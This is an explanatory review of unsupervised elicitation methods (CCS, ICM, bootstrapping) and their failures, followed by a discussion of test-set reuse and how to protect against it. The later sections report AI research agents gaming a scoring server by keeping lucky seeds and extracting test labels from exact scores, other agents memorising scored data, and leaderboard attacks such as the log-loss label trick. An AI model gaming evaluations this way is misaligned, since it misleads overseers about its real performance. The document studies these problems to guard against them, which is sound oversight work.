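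In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that those datasets were too clean. They built new ones with three problems they expect in real use: a feature more prominent than truth, uneven labels, and questions the model can't answer. No method they tried reliably handled any of these problems.

### Training on easy questions

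Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted the questions in four datasets by difficulty, using measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. They gave a model easy questions with correct answers, either as training data or as about ten examples in a prompt, and tested it on hard questions. Their score compares this model with one given the same number of hard questions and one given none:

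supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Like the recovery measure of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, this ratio starts from what the strong model can do without help.

One of the datasets, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Easy questions require combining one or two facts, and hard ones four or five. On this and the other datasets, Llama 2 usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The share recovered shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Easy questions can be the better choice if their labels are more accurate. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

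These ratios don't show that the models did as well as they could have. To keep enough hard questions for testing, the team trained on only 160 examples in its main comparisons. A model trained on thousands of hard questions might do much better. The models may also have memorised some of the hard answers. In OpenAI's chess test, by contrast, training on easy puzzles didn't improve performance on hard ones.

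Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, instead trained an evaluator to judge whether solutions to easier competition problems, and the steps in them, were right. They then used it to score solutions to problems of all five difficulty levels, including the two hardest, for which it had seen no labels. When a model wrote many solutions to a problem, weighting each solution's vote by the evaluator's score beat a simple majority vote, especially on the hard problems. For coding problems, using an evaluator trained on introductory problems to pick the best of 16 programs raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%.

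Using the evaluator as a reward model did much less for hard problems. The best small model trained this way solved 34.0% of the test problems, up from 28.8%, and slightly outscored an earlier model trained on all levels. But on the hard problems its score rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, about three more problems out of 262. Almost all the improvement came on the kind of problems people had labelled.

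### Looking for answers that fit together

Unsupervised elicitation also assumes that the model already knows much of what its users want to find out. An early method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and feeds both to the model. A probe, which is a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, then gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*₊ and *p*₋. Training minimises

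(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident that one of the statements is false. On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The loss doesn't determine whether a high probe output means "true" or "false", so the team tried both readings and reported the better accuracy.

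Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that support one another. The score for a set of labels is

α × (predictability) − (number of contradictions).

Predictability is high when the model, shown all the other labels, would give each example the label it has. The number α sets how much this counts. The search works as follows:

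1. Give random labels to about eight examples.
2. Pick another example and have the model label it, with the labelled examples in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, choose the consistent pair of labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, usually discard the change, and do so more often as the search goes on.

Without a rule against contradictions, the search could label everything "true", since such labels are very easy to predict. This happened almost every time on chat comparisons. The rule for those comparisons is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. For mathematics, the rule is that two solutions with different answers can't both be right.

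The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 models using ICM's labels, correct labels, or labels from single crowdworkers.

| Task | What the model judges | ICM | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is right | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer is true, where a common misconception may tempt people | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
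| Alpaca | Whether one chat reply is more helpful and harmless than another | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Blog posts | Which of two posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so on that task the method brought out an ability greater than a human supervisor's. The team also used a version of ICM to train a reward model, then used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model rated this assistant about as highly as an assistant trained using Anthropic's own human labels. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

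Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing. It can find a concept the model already associates with the task, but not a preference known only to the supervisor.

### How hard the original datasets were

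ICM may have succeeded partly because these datasets are easy to do well on. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods worked nearly as well. They had a base model label the training examples, removed contradictions and fine-tuned the model on the result. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this almost matched training on a similar number of correct labels. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of prompts with correct labels.

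The baseline was also artificially low because the original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. Removing the space improved the results without any training. The possible gain from training was also small. Training with correct labels for the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets added about 10 percentage points, and the simple methods mostly gained less or collapsed.

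On TruthfulQA, the rule against contradictions revealed information about the correct labels, because it grouped answers by whether those labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and several proposed answers are false. The rule implied that these answers were either all true or all false, so if the model recognised one as false, it could label the rest correctly without knowing anything about them. A method can therefore benefit from the ground truth even without training on any correct labels.

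Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search ended. As in OpenAI's early-stopping experiment, only someone with correct labels could have stopped at the peak.

### A feature more prominent than truth

CCS assumes that few features besides truth behave consistently when a statement is negated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy the CCS training objective. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities add to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0. Which property the probe finds depends on what stands out in the model's internal activity.

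To test this, the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Unsupervised probes that had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50% accuracy, and many now sorted the reviews by the added word. When the text instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted what Alice thought.

Canavan and colleagues looked for features more likely to occur in practice, and tested more methods on them. All the methods used Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

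| Method | Labels it uses | How it judges a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | Asks the model whether the claim is true |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The model's own answers | Shows the model its earlier answers as examples, and repeats |
| CCS | None | Looks for a consistent and confident probe |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | None | Uses the direction in which the differences between paired statements vary most |
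| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels for statements about which number is larger | Applies the same probe to the hard questions |

They compared these with random baselines and with prompts and probes that used correct labels. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and had produced similarly accurate labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats bootstrapping and ICM as related ways of making a model's answers cohere, so they may well share weaknesses. Still, the experiments did not test ICM itself or any weak-to-strong training.

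The first test paired each GSM8K problem with one right and one wrong solution. In one version, the prompt included "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. Other versions changed the punctuation or tense of one solution.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
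| Unusual punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so relying on a professor's answer is reasonable for a model that can't solve the problem. In this dataset the professor was right only half the time, which is hard to detect without labels. A supervisor would face the same difficulty if most people held a mistaken belief and the model had learned it from their writing.

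The other tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the task was to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. In a third dataset, of comments from a news site, the task was to identify sexually explicit comments. Every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

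*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), proposes grouping similar examples and removing each group's average activity, so that the feature separating the groups no longer dominates. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the problems with a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

### Almost all safe

People who monitor AI agents will mostly see harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with ten-command records of agents carrying out system administration tasks. In the malicious records, the agent also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The training set contained 50%, 99% or 100% safe records, and the methods were not given the percentage. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe record above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5.

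When 99% or 100% of the training records were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. That probe never uses the training records, so their balance can't affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached on balanced data. Scores were fairly low even with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's summary of the work, attributes this to prominent features such as length.

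The records also contain a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe records but in none of the malicious ones. A method that could recognise the weaker model's commands, and guessed about the rest, would score

0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79,

without knowing anything about malware. This is the same kind of clue as the authorship of programs in Anthropic's code task, and it makes even the successful 0.87 harder to interpret.

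The team repeated the test with GSM8K solutions, varying the share of correct ones in the training set from 0% to 100%. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when every solution was correct than when half were. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data.

### How balanced labels can flatter a method

Balanced labels remove the advantage of always giving the more common answer, and Anthropic's code task had them at every level of difficulty. But balanced labels also help any method that assumes them, such as OpenAI's confidence loss, which treated exactly half of each batch as correct.

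Suppose a method of this kind ranks every safe record above every malicious one, then labels the top half safe and flags the bottom half. On a balanced set of 1,000 records, it makes no mistakes. If only 10 are malicious, it still flags 500, including 490 safe ones, so its accuracy is 51%.

In the original CCS experiments, assuming evenly split labels raised accuracy about as much as CCS itself did. The researchers had balanced all ten datasets. Plain prompting averaged 62.8% accuracy, and adjusting the prompted model's answers so that half came out each way raised this to 67.2%. CCS added another 4 points. Using the adjusted baseline was fair to prompting because it made the comparison harder for CCS, but these results don't show how either method would do on data with uneven labels.

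CCS also relies on balanced labels when it prepares the data for the probe. It subtracts the model's average activation on all the "Yes" statements from its activation on each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements. This is meant to remove the effect of the word itself, but Angsten and Hays (2023) pointed out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that with uneven labels it also removes information about truth.

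A simplified model shows why. Suppose the activity for a "Yes" statement is *w* + *t* if the statement is true and *w* − *t* if it is false, where *w* is the effect of the word "Yes" and *t* is the effect of truth. If "Yes" is the right answer to a fraction π of the questions, the average activity over the "Yes" statements is *w* + (2π − 1)*t*. Subtracting this average leaves 2(1 − π)*t* for the true statements and −2π*t* for the false ones.

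| Questions whose right answer is "Yes" | Left for true "Yes" statements | Left for false "Yes" statements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | *t* | −*t* |
| 90% | 0.2*t* | −1.8*t* |
| 99% | 0.02*t* | −1.98*t* |
| 100% | 0 | None in the training set |

When 99% of the answers are the same, nearly every training example gives almost no information about truth, so the probe is more likely to learn something else. This fits the poor results on GSM8K when every solution was correct. But by the same calculation, results should be equally poor when every solution is wrong, and Canavan and colleagues found no poor results in that case. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

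Their score depends only on how a method ranks items, so it doesn't count errors caused by a badly placed threshold. People using the method to catch malicious commands would also have to choose a threshold, and could easily get worse results than they would expect from the scores.

For some tasks, a method can legitimately assume balanced labels. If a dataset contains both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" for every pair of replies, and ties are impossible, exactly half of the claims are true, and a real supervisor would know this. Datasets of single programs, solutions or command records have no such guarantee. A testbed for those can keep a balanced test set to make scores easy to read, but it should vary the balance of the training data and hide that balance from the method.

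### Questions with no right answer

Standard testbeds contain only questions with known answers, so a method never has to signal uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions. In one item, the question is how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and the answer given is that it should be a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method should give correct solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and opinions scores in between.

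The team measured how well methods ranked the mathematics solutions, and also how confident they were about mathematics compared with politics. If *G* stands for the scores on mathematics and *P* for those on politics,

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(mean of *G* − mean of *P*)²].

Suppose half of the mathematics solutions score 1 and half score −1, so their variance is 1. Relative confidence is then 100% if every opinion scores 0, and 50% if half of the opinions score 1 and half score −1.

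Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mainly separated mathematics from politics, while bootstrapping evaluated the mathematics well but marked all politically liberal answers as correct.

The test is artificial, as the team acknowledges, because the two kinds of question look so different. A method could do well by detecting political questions and giving them all a middling score. The probe trained on correct labels could have learned to do this, because every opinion in its training data had a target of 0.5. A mix of mathematics problems that the model can and can't solve would better test whether a method detects the limits of the model's knowledge.

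### Two attempts at a remedy

Canavan and colleagues tried combining the two approaches. They trained one probe with the CCS loss on the hard questions and correct labels on the easy ones, hoping the labels would steer it away from irrelevant features.

They also tried ensembles, which add up the predictions of 128 or 256 probes. If the most prominent feature is the wrong one, another probe might still pick up truth. Each probe was either a random direction in the model's activations or one of the main directions that PCA found. One version weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the rest of the ensemble, and another by how well it did on the easy questions.

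The clearest success was on LIAR, where ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods whose answers followed accuracy more than political leaning. They were less successful on the news comments. With 99% or 100% safe records, every combination and ensemble stayed at or below 0.75, and none fixed the overconfidence about politics. A PCA ensemble weighted by the easy questions also ranked the mathematics solutions worse than other methods did.

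For uneven labels, the team suggests having the model roughly label the training data, then resampling it to balance the labels. They did not test this, and they warn that a misleading feature or an unanswerable question could corrupt the rough labels too.

A real user wouldn't have the correct labels needed to discover any of these failures. Canavan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test new methods on data with the defects they expect in practice. Their own datasets don't cover every such defect. In particular, none involves an AI system that deliberately interferes with attempts to find out what it knows.

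## When a method can query the test score many times

A test score is a fair estimate of how a method would do on new questions if researchers score the method only once, after finishing it. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' study could make unlimited submissions, and they used the scores to decide what to try next. The researchers acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a method. This applied to the out-of-distribution questions too, since the agents also got scores on those.

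*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If researchers instead choose the model with the lowest test error, that error will understate how often the model is wrong on new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, call this difference the adaptivity gap. In terms of accuracy, it is

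accuracy on the test set − accuracy on all questions of the same kind.

The gap can grow if a developer keeps whichever version scored well by luck on these particular questions, or works out some of the answers from the scores.

### Choosing the luckiest submission

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model would get 70% of such questions right in the long run. The standard error of its score is

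√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0145,

or about 1.4 percentage points. If the teacher and the ceiling are 10 points apart, that is about 0.14 of PGR. Now suppose an agent submits many models that are all equally good and make independent mistakes, and reports the best score.

| Submissions | Average excess of the best score over the true accuracy | Excess in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.22 |
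| 100 | 3.6 points | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 points | 0.47 |

The highest-scoring of 100 submissions looks 0.36 better than it is, although all 100 are equally good. Most of this excess appears within the first ten submissions. With 10,000 test questions, the excess would be only about 0.11.

Real submissions usually come from similar models trained on similar data, so they tend to get the same questions right. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this as a reason why reusing a test set does less damage than the simple calculation suggests. If a test happens to suit all the models, their scores rise together, and that luck doesn't affect which one is chosen. Only the questions on which the models disagree affect the choice. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would disagree on 42% of two-answer questions. If the agent's models disagree on only 10%, the best of 100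 looks about 0.18 better than it is, half as much as before.

Submissions also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score may well be among the best, even though its score is too high.

Wen and colleagues' agents sometimes deliberately searched for lucky results. In the most extreme case, an agent trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the one with the best PGR, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Some seeds produce better models, so the improvement may not have been entirely luck. But a supervisor without correct labels could not tell which seed to keep, just as OpenAI's team could not have found the best moment to stop training without them. The agents also used seeds legitimately. Their method with a PGR of 0.93 trained 16 models with different seeds, dropped the most extreme predictions and averaged the rest, which requires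 no test scores.

### Combining many scores

An agent can gain more by combining the information in many scores than by keeping the best submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed this for public leaderboards, on which contestants in machine learning competitions see their scores while they are still working. Their attack needs no model at all:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
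2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The table gives approximate expected scores on 1,000 two-answer questions.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote of the kept ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
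| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

On new questions, both would score 50%. A researcher who looked only at the leaderboard could mistake the 71% for real ability.

Honest researchers can get a similar result by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random features and a random label. The analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

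### Reading labels from the score

With two-answer questions, an exact score can also reveal the label of a particular question, because changing its answer makes the score rise or fall. On a test of 1,000 questions with a 10-point gap between teacher and ceiling, changing one answer moves the PGR by 0.01, so even a PGR rounded to two decimal places reveals the label.

Wen and colleagues' agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test question, then used this trick to extract the labels of the five most uncertain ones. If their guesses on these questions were no better than chance, the five labels would correct two or three answers, adding 0.02 or 0.03 to the PGR in this example. An agent could increase this small gain by repeating the trick until it had every label.

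A method that changes one answer at a time needs about 1,000 submissions to learn the labels for 1,000 questions, but it could use fewer by testing several questions at once. Accuracy on 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so one score can carry at most log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits of information. The labels together contain about 1,000 bits, so learning them all takes at least about 100 submissions.

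Some other scores reveal more. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, attacked a contest that scored probabilities by log loss. This score penalises a contestant by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to the right answer. An attacker can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels produces a different total. The table shows how this would work for three yes-or-no questions, using logarithms to base 2.

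| Question | Probability given to "yes" | Extra penalty if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | 4/5 | 2 |
| C | 16/17 | 4 |

If the total extra penalty is 5, the answers to A and C must be "no" and the answer to B "yes". The attacker gives all the other questions a probability of 50%, so their contribution to the score is known in advance.

The contest was on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and contestants had to classify 512 medical images into three categories. Whitehill probed up to six images per submission and learned every label after 98 submissions, within the limit of five a day. Without training a model, Whitehill got a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 on the leaderboard. The final ranking used a larger set of images. Whitehill had submitted equal probabilities for the unseen ones and fell to 225th place.

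Another common measure, which EleutherAI used in its replication, is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) shows that this score can also reveal a few labels with certainty if the attacker already has a good model and knows how common each label is. An attacker who knows that a testbed's labels are balanced already knows how common each one is.

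In their follow-up study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents submit trained models instead of predictions. This prevents agents from changing individual answers, but they can still choose a random seed that happens to score well.

### Why heavy reuse has often done little harm

Researchers compared image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, and this reuse seems to have done little damage. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the popular CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, though these drops alone don't prove overfitting.

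But the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old test images, the newer models' advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop.

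Kaggle contests provide a more direct comparison, because the site usually divides the test questions at random into a public part, which produces the scores contestants see, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting, even in a contest with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top submissions, the scores typically differed by less than one point. The clearest exceptions were contests that had very small test sets (one had only 90 public questions) or did not divide the questions at random. For contests scored by accuracy, the paper suggests using at least 10,000 test questions.

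More recently, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of choosing settings by test score in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets, including three language tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, including the seed, and chose one by validation score and one by test score. On the language tasks, choosing by test score raised reported accuracy by 0.2 to 2.8 points on average.

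That hardly affected comparisons when every model had the same advantage. The ranking of the eight models stayed the same on three datasets, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two. When only one model at a time had the advantage, it overtook at least one other model in 18 of the 40 cases.

For oversight research, it therefore matters whether competing methods had similar access to the test score. In Wen and colleagues' study, the agents searched for 800 hours in total, while two researchers spent seven days tuning the published methods, a difference that seems to favor the agents. An inflation of 2.8 points may not matter on an ordinary leaderboard, but it adds 0.28 to PGR when the teacher and ceiling are 10 points apart.

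Oversight testbeds are also often much smaller than the public test sets that held up well. The AIME, for example, supplies only 60 problems. Their questions usually have two possible answers, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 categories. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a test set with many categories is harder to overfit. The same paper found no harm from overtuning in about 60% of automated searches for good settings.

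### When AI agents do the searching

Blum and Hardt suggest that human researchers are partly protected by their habits. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above their previous best ignore small differences, so they learn little about individual questions. An AI agent can do the same, but it can also make hundreds of submissions designed to extract information. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that their random search, which never used one score to choose the next settings, could understate the effect of a search that does.

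Keeping results short may offer some protection. Dwork and colleagues point out that shorter results reveal less about the data behind them, so later steps of an analysis are less likely to overfit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI research agents that repeatedly change a training script and request feedback from a validation set. It warns that such an agent's validation score can in principle differ greatly from its model's true performance.

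How much an agent overfits also depends on the agent. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gave two leading agents the same task and instructions to improve a score. One kept to general solutions even when this lowered its score, while the other memorised the rows of data on which it was scored. Each behaved the same way in every run. A comparison by score alone would have favoured the agent that memorised. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) likewise reports that leading language models searching for better programs fitted them to a reused benchmark without being prompted to game it.

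*AIRA_2* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that compete in Kaggle-style contests. The agents choose their final entry by its validation score, but earlier experiments found that choosing by the hidden test score would have raised the share of contests in which they won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report themselves, and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final entry. Some of the gap must also be luck, since choosing by test score favors entries that happened to do well on those particular test questions.

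An automated research system may have selection by test score built in. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project from idea to finished paper. In each system, the component that picks the most promising experiment to develop or report can see the test results.

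To find out whether the system used test scores, the researchers took five experiments from each of 20 projects, with the same ranking on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

| | Agent Laboratory: original scores | Agent Laboratory: reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2: original scores | AI Scientist v2: reversed test scores |
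|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the experiment with the best training and validation results | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Chose the one with the worst | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems relied on the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 more heavily. Neither system trained on test data when the researchers checked for that separately, so a safeguard against such leaks would have missed the problem. A human researcher might also abandon an experiment after a bad test result, but would then need new test data to evaluate the replacement fairly.

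Readers of the finished paper would have trouble noticing this kind of selection. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to tell projects with it from projects without it, where guessing would be right half the time. The model was right in 53.5% of cases when it saw only the paper, and in 70% when it also saw the code and the logs of every experiment. Even with the code and logs, it wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without such selection. The researchers recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research.

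### Giving away less with each score

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of search. With any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. This is not surprising, since an agent can extract five labels with six submissions, and in the earlier example the best of ten equally good models already looks 0.22 better.

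A strict limit on queries also slows down honest work. In ordinary machine learning, developers can check their ideas on a labelled validation set between tests. Wen and colleagues' agents had no correct labels, so without the server they would have had to judge their ideas by indirect signs such as consistency.

A server can instead return less precise scores. Blum and Hardt calculate that rounding gives little protection unless the rounding steps are at least about 1/√*n* for a test of *n* questions. For 1,000 questions, that is 3.2 percentage points, or 0.32 in PGR if the gap is 10 points. Kaggle rounded to the fifth decimal place, which is far too fine to help.

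Their own method, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best:

1. Compare the new submission's score with the best score released so far.
2. If it is higher by more than a set margin, release it, rounded to a multiple of that margin.
3. Otherwise, repeat the previous best score.

An agent that changes one answer learns nothing, because the change is smaller than the margin. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, a margin of one point lets the released score rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the agent makes. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score grows at most with the cube root of log(*k*) / *n*, where *k* is the number of submissions. With exact scores, an attacker can make the error grow with the square root of *k* / *n*, which increases much faster with *k*.

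Another version sets the margin automatically by comparing the new submission, question by question, with the previous best. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed.

The Ladder's main drawback is that it hides small improvements from agents. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 questions, the automatic margin is about one point, or 0.1 of PGR. An agent with four ideas worth half a point each would see no change in the reported score from any of them alone. It also wouldn't learn whether a failed idea was slightly worse or much worse.

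A team of agents weakens the protection if each agent has its own Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Wen and colleagues' nine agents shared their findings, so the whole team would need to share a single Ladder.

Reporting separate scores for several test sets or criteria also reveals more about the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. In simulated attacks on four language model benchmarks, richer feedback consistently led to more inflated scores and more false winners. The Ladder attends only to clear improvements, and the paper also questions how far doing so can explain why reusing benchmarks has seemed safe.

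*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling a self-improving agent only whether each change passed. Its method, REUSE, divides the allowed risk of error among all the sequences of decisions the agent might see, so that each acceptance remains statistically valid.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy allows precise scores as long as the developer isn't overfitting. Their procedure, Thresholdout, keeps a hidden set of labelled examples, called the holdout, and answers each request as follows:

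1. Calculate the score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, return the training score. The developer learns only that they agree.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, return the holdout score with some random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The procedure also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer can't find its exact position. The number of requests it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as only a limited number of those requests reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers made 20 of the features slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

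In a weak-to-strong testbed, the agents' training set has no correct labels, so the server would need another source for the score in step 1. The proof allows any initial estimate, so researchers could keep an extra labelled development set on the server. The agents might then overfit the development set, but researchers would see this as a growing difference between the development and holdout scores.

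The loss of precision is harder to avoid. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 4 percentage points with 10,000 holdout examples, and their formal proof requires a larger one. With a 10-point gap between teacher and ceiling, a 4-point error in the score is an error of 0.4 in PGR, which is larger than the excess from choosing the best of 100 independent submissions.

### A final test used once

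Researchers can also let agents use one set of scores freely and judge the result on another. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), automated research agents get as much feedback as they want from a development score, but an improvement counts only if it carries over to a test score that played no part in the search. Whitehill likewise concludes from the Kaggle attack that the final ranking should use only examples on which contestants never received a score.

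This remedy leaves the agents' feedback intact and removes inflation from both luck and leaked labels. Its main drawback is that it needs a lot of data. At 70% accuracy and with a 10-point gap, estimating PGR with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2,100 fresh questions, and a standard error of 0.05 takes 8,400. A set of 60 AIME problems is far too small for this. Researchers also need a new final test if they go back to improve the method after a disappointing result.

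Fresh questions from the same source still can't expose a shortcut that runs through the whole source, such as counting answers in mathematics.

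## Comparing AI agents with human researchers, and testing their methods on new tasks

On the chat task in Wen and colleagues' April 2026 study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers. The agents' work cost about $18,000. The agents clearly improved on the methods they started from. But they and the researchers worked under very different conditions, so it is much less clear that the agents did better than people could have under the same conditions.

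### What each side had to work with

| | Two researchers | Nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tune four published methods | Invent, test and combine any methods |
| Starting point | Earlier papers | Working code for the researchers' baselines, and a different vague hint for each agent |
| Time | Seven days | Five days, 800 agent-hours |
| Submissions for a test score | No figure given | Unlimited |
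| Tools | No details given | Training code, a shared forum and shared code storage |
| Disqualified entries | None mentioned | Some on mathematics and code, number not given |
| Cost | No figure given | About $22 per agent-hour |

If the researchers worked eight hours a day, together they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. But the difference in task matters more. The researchers were producing a baseline, so their 0.23 measures how well known methods work on this dataset, not how far two people could get in a week if they were free to invent new ones. The agents also received the researchers' baseline code, so some of the human work contributed to the agents' 0.97.

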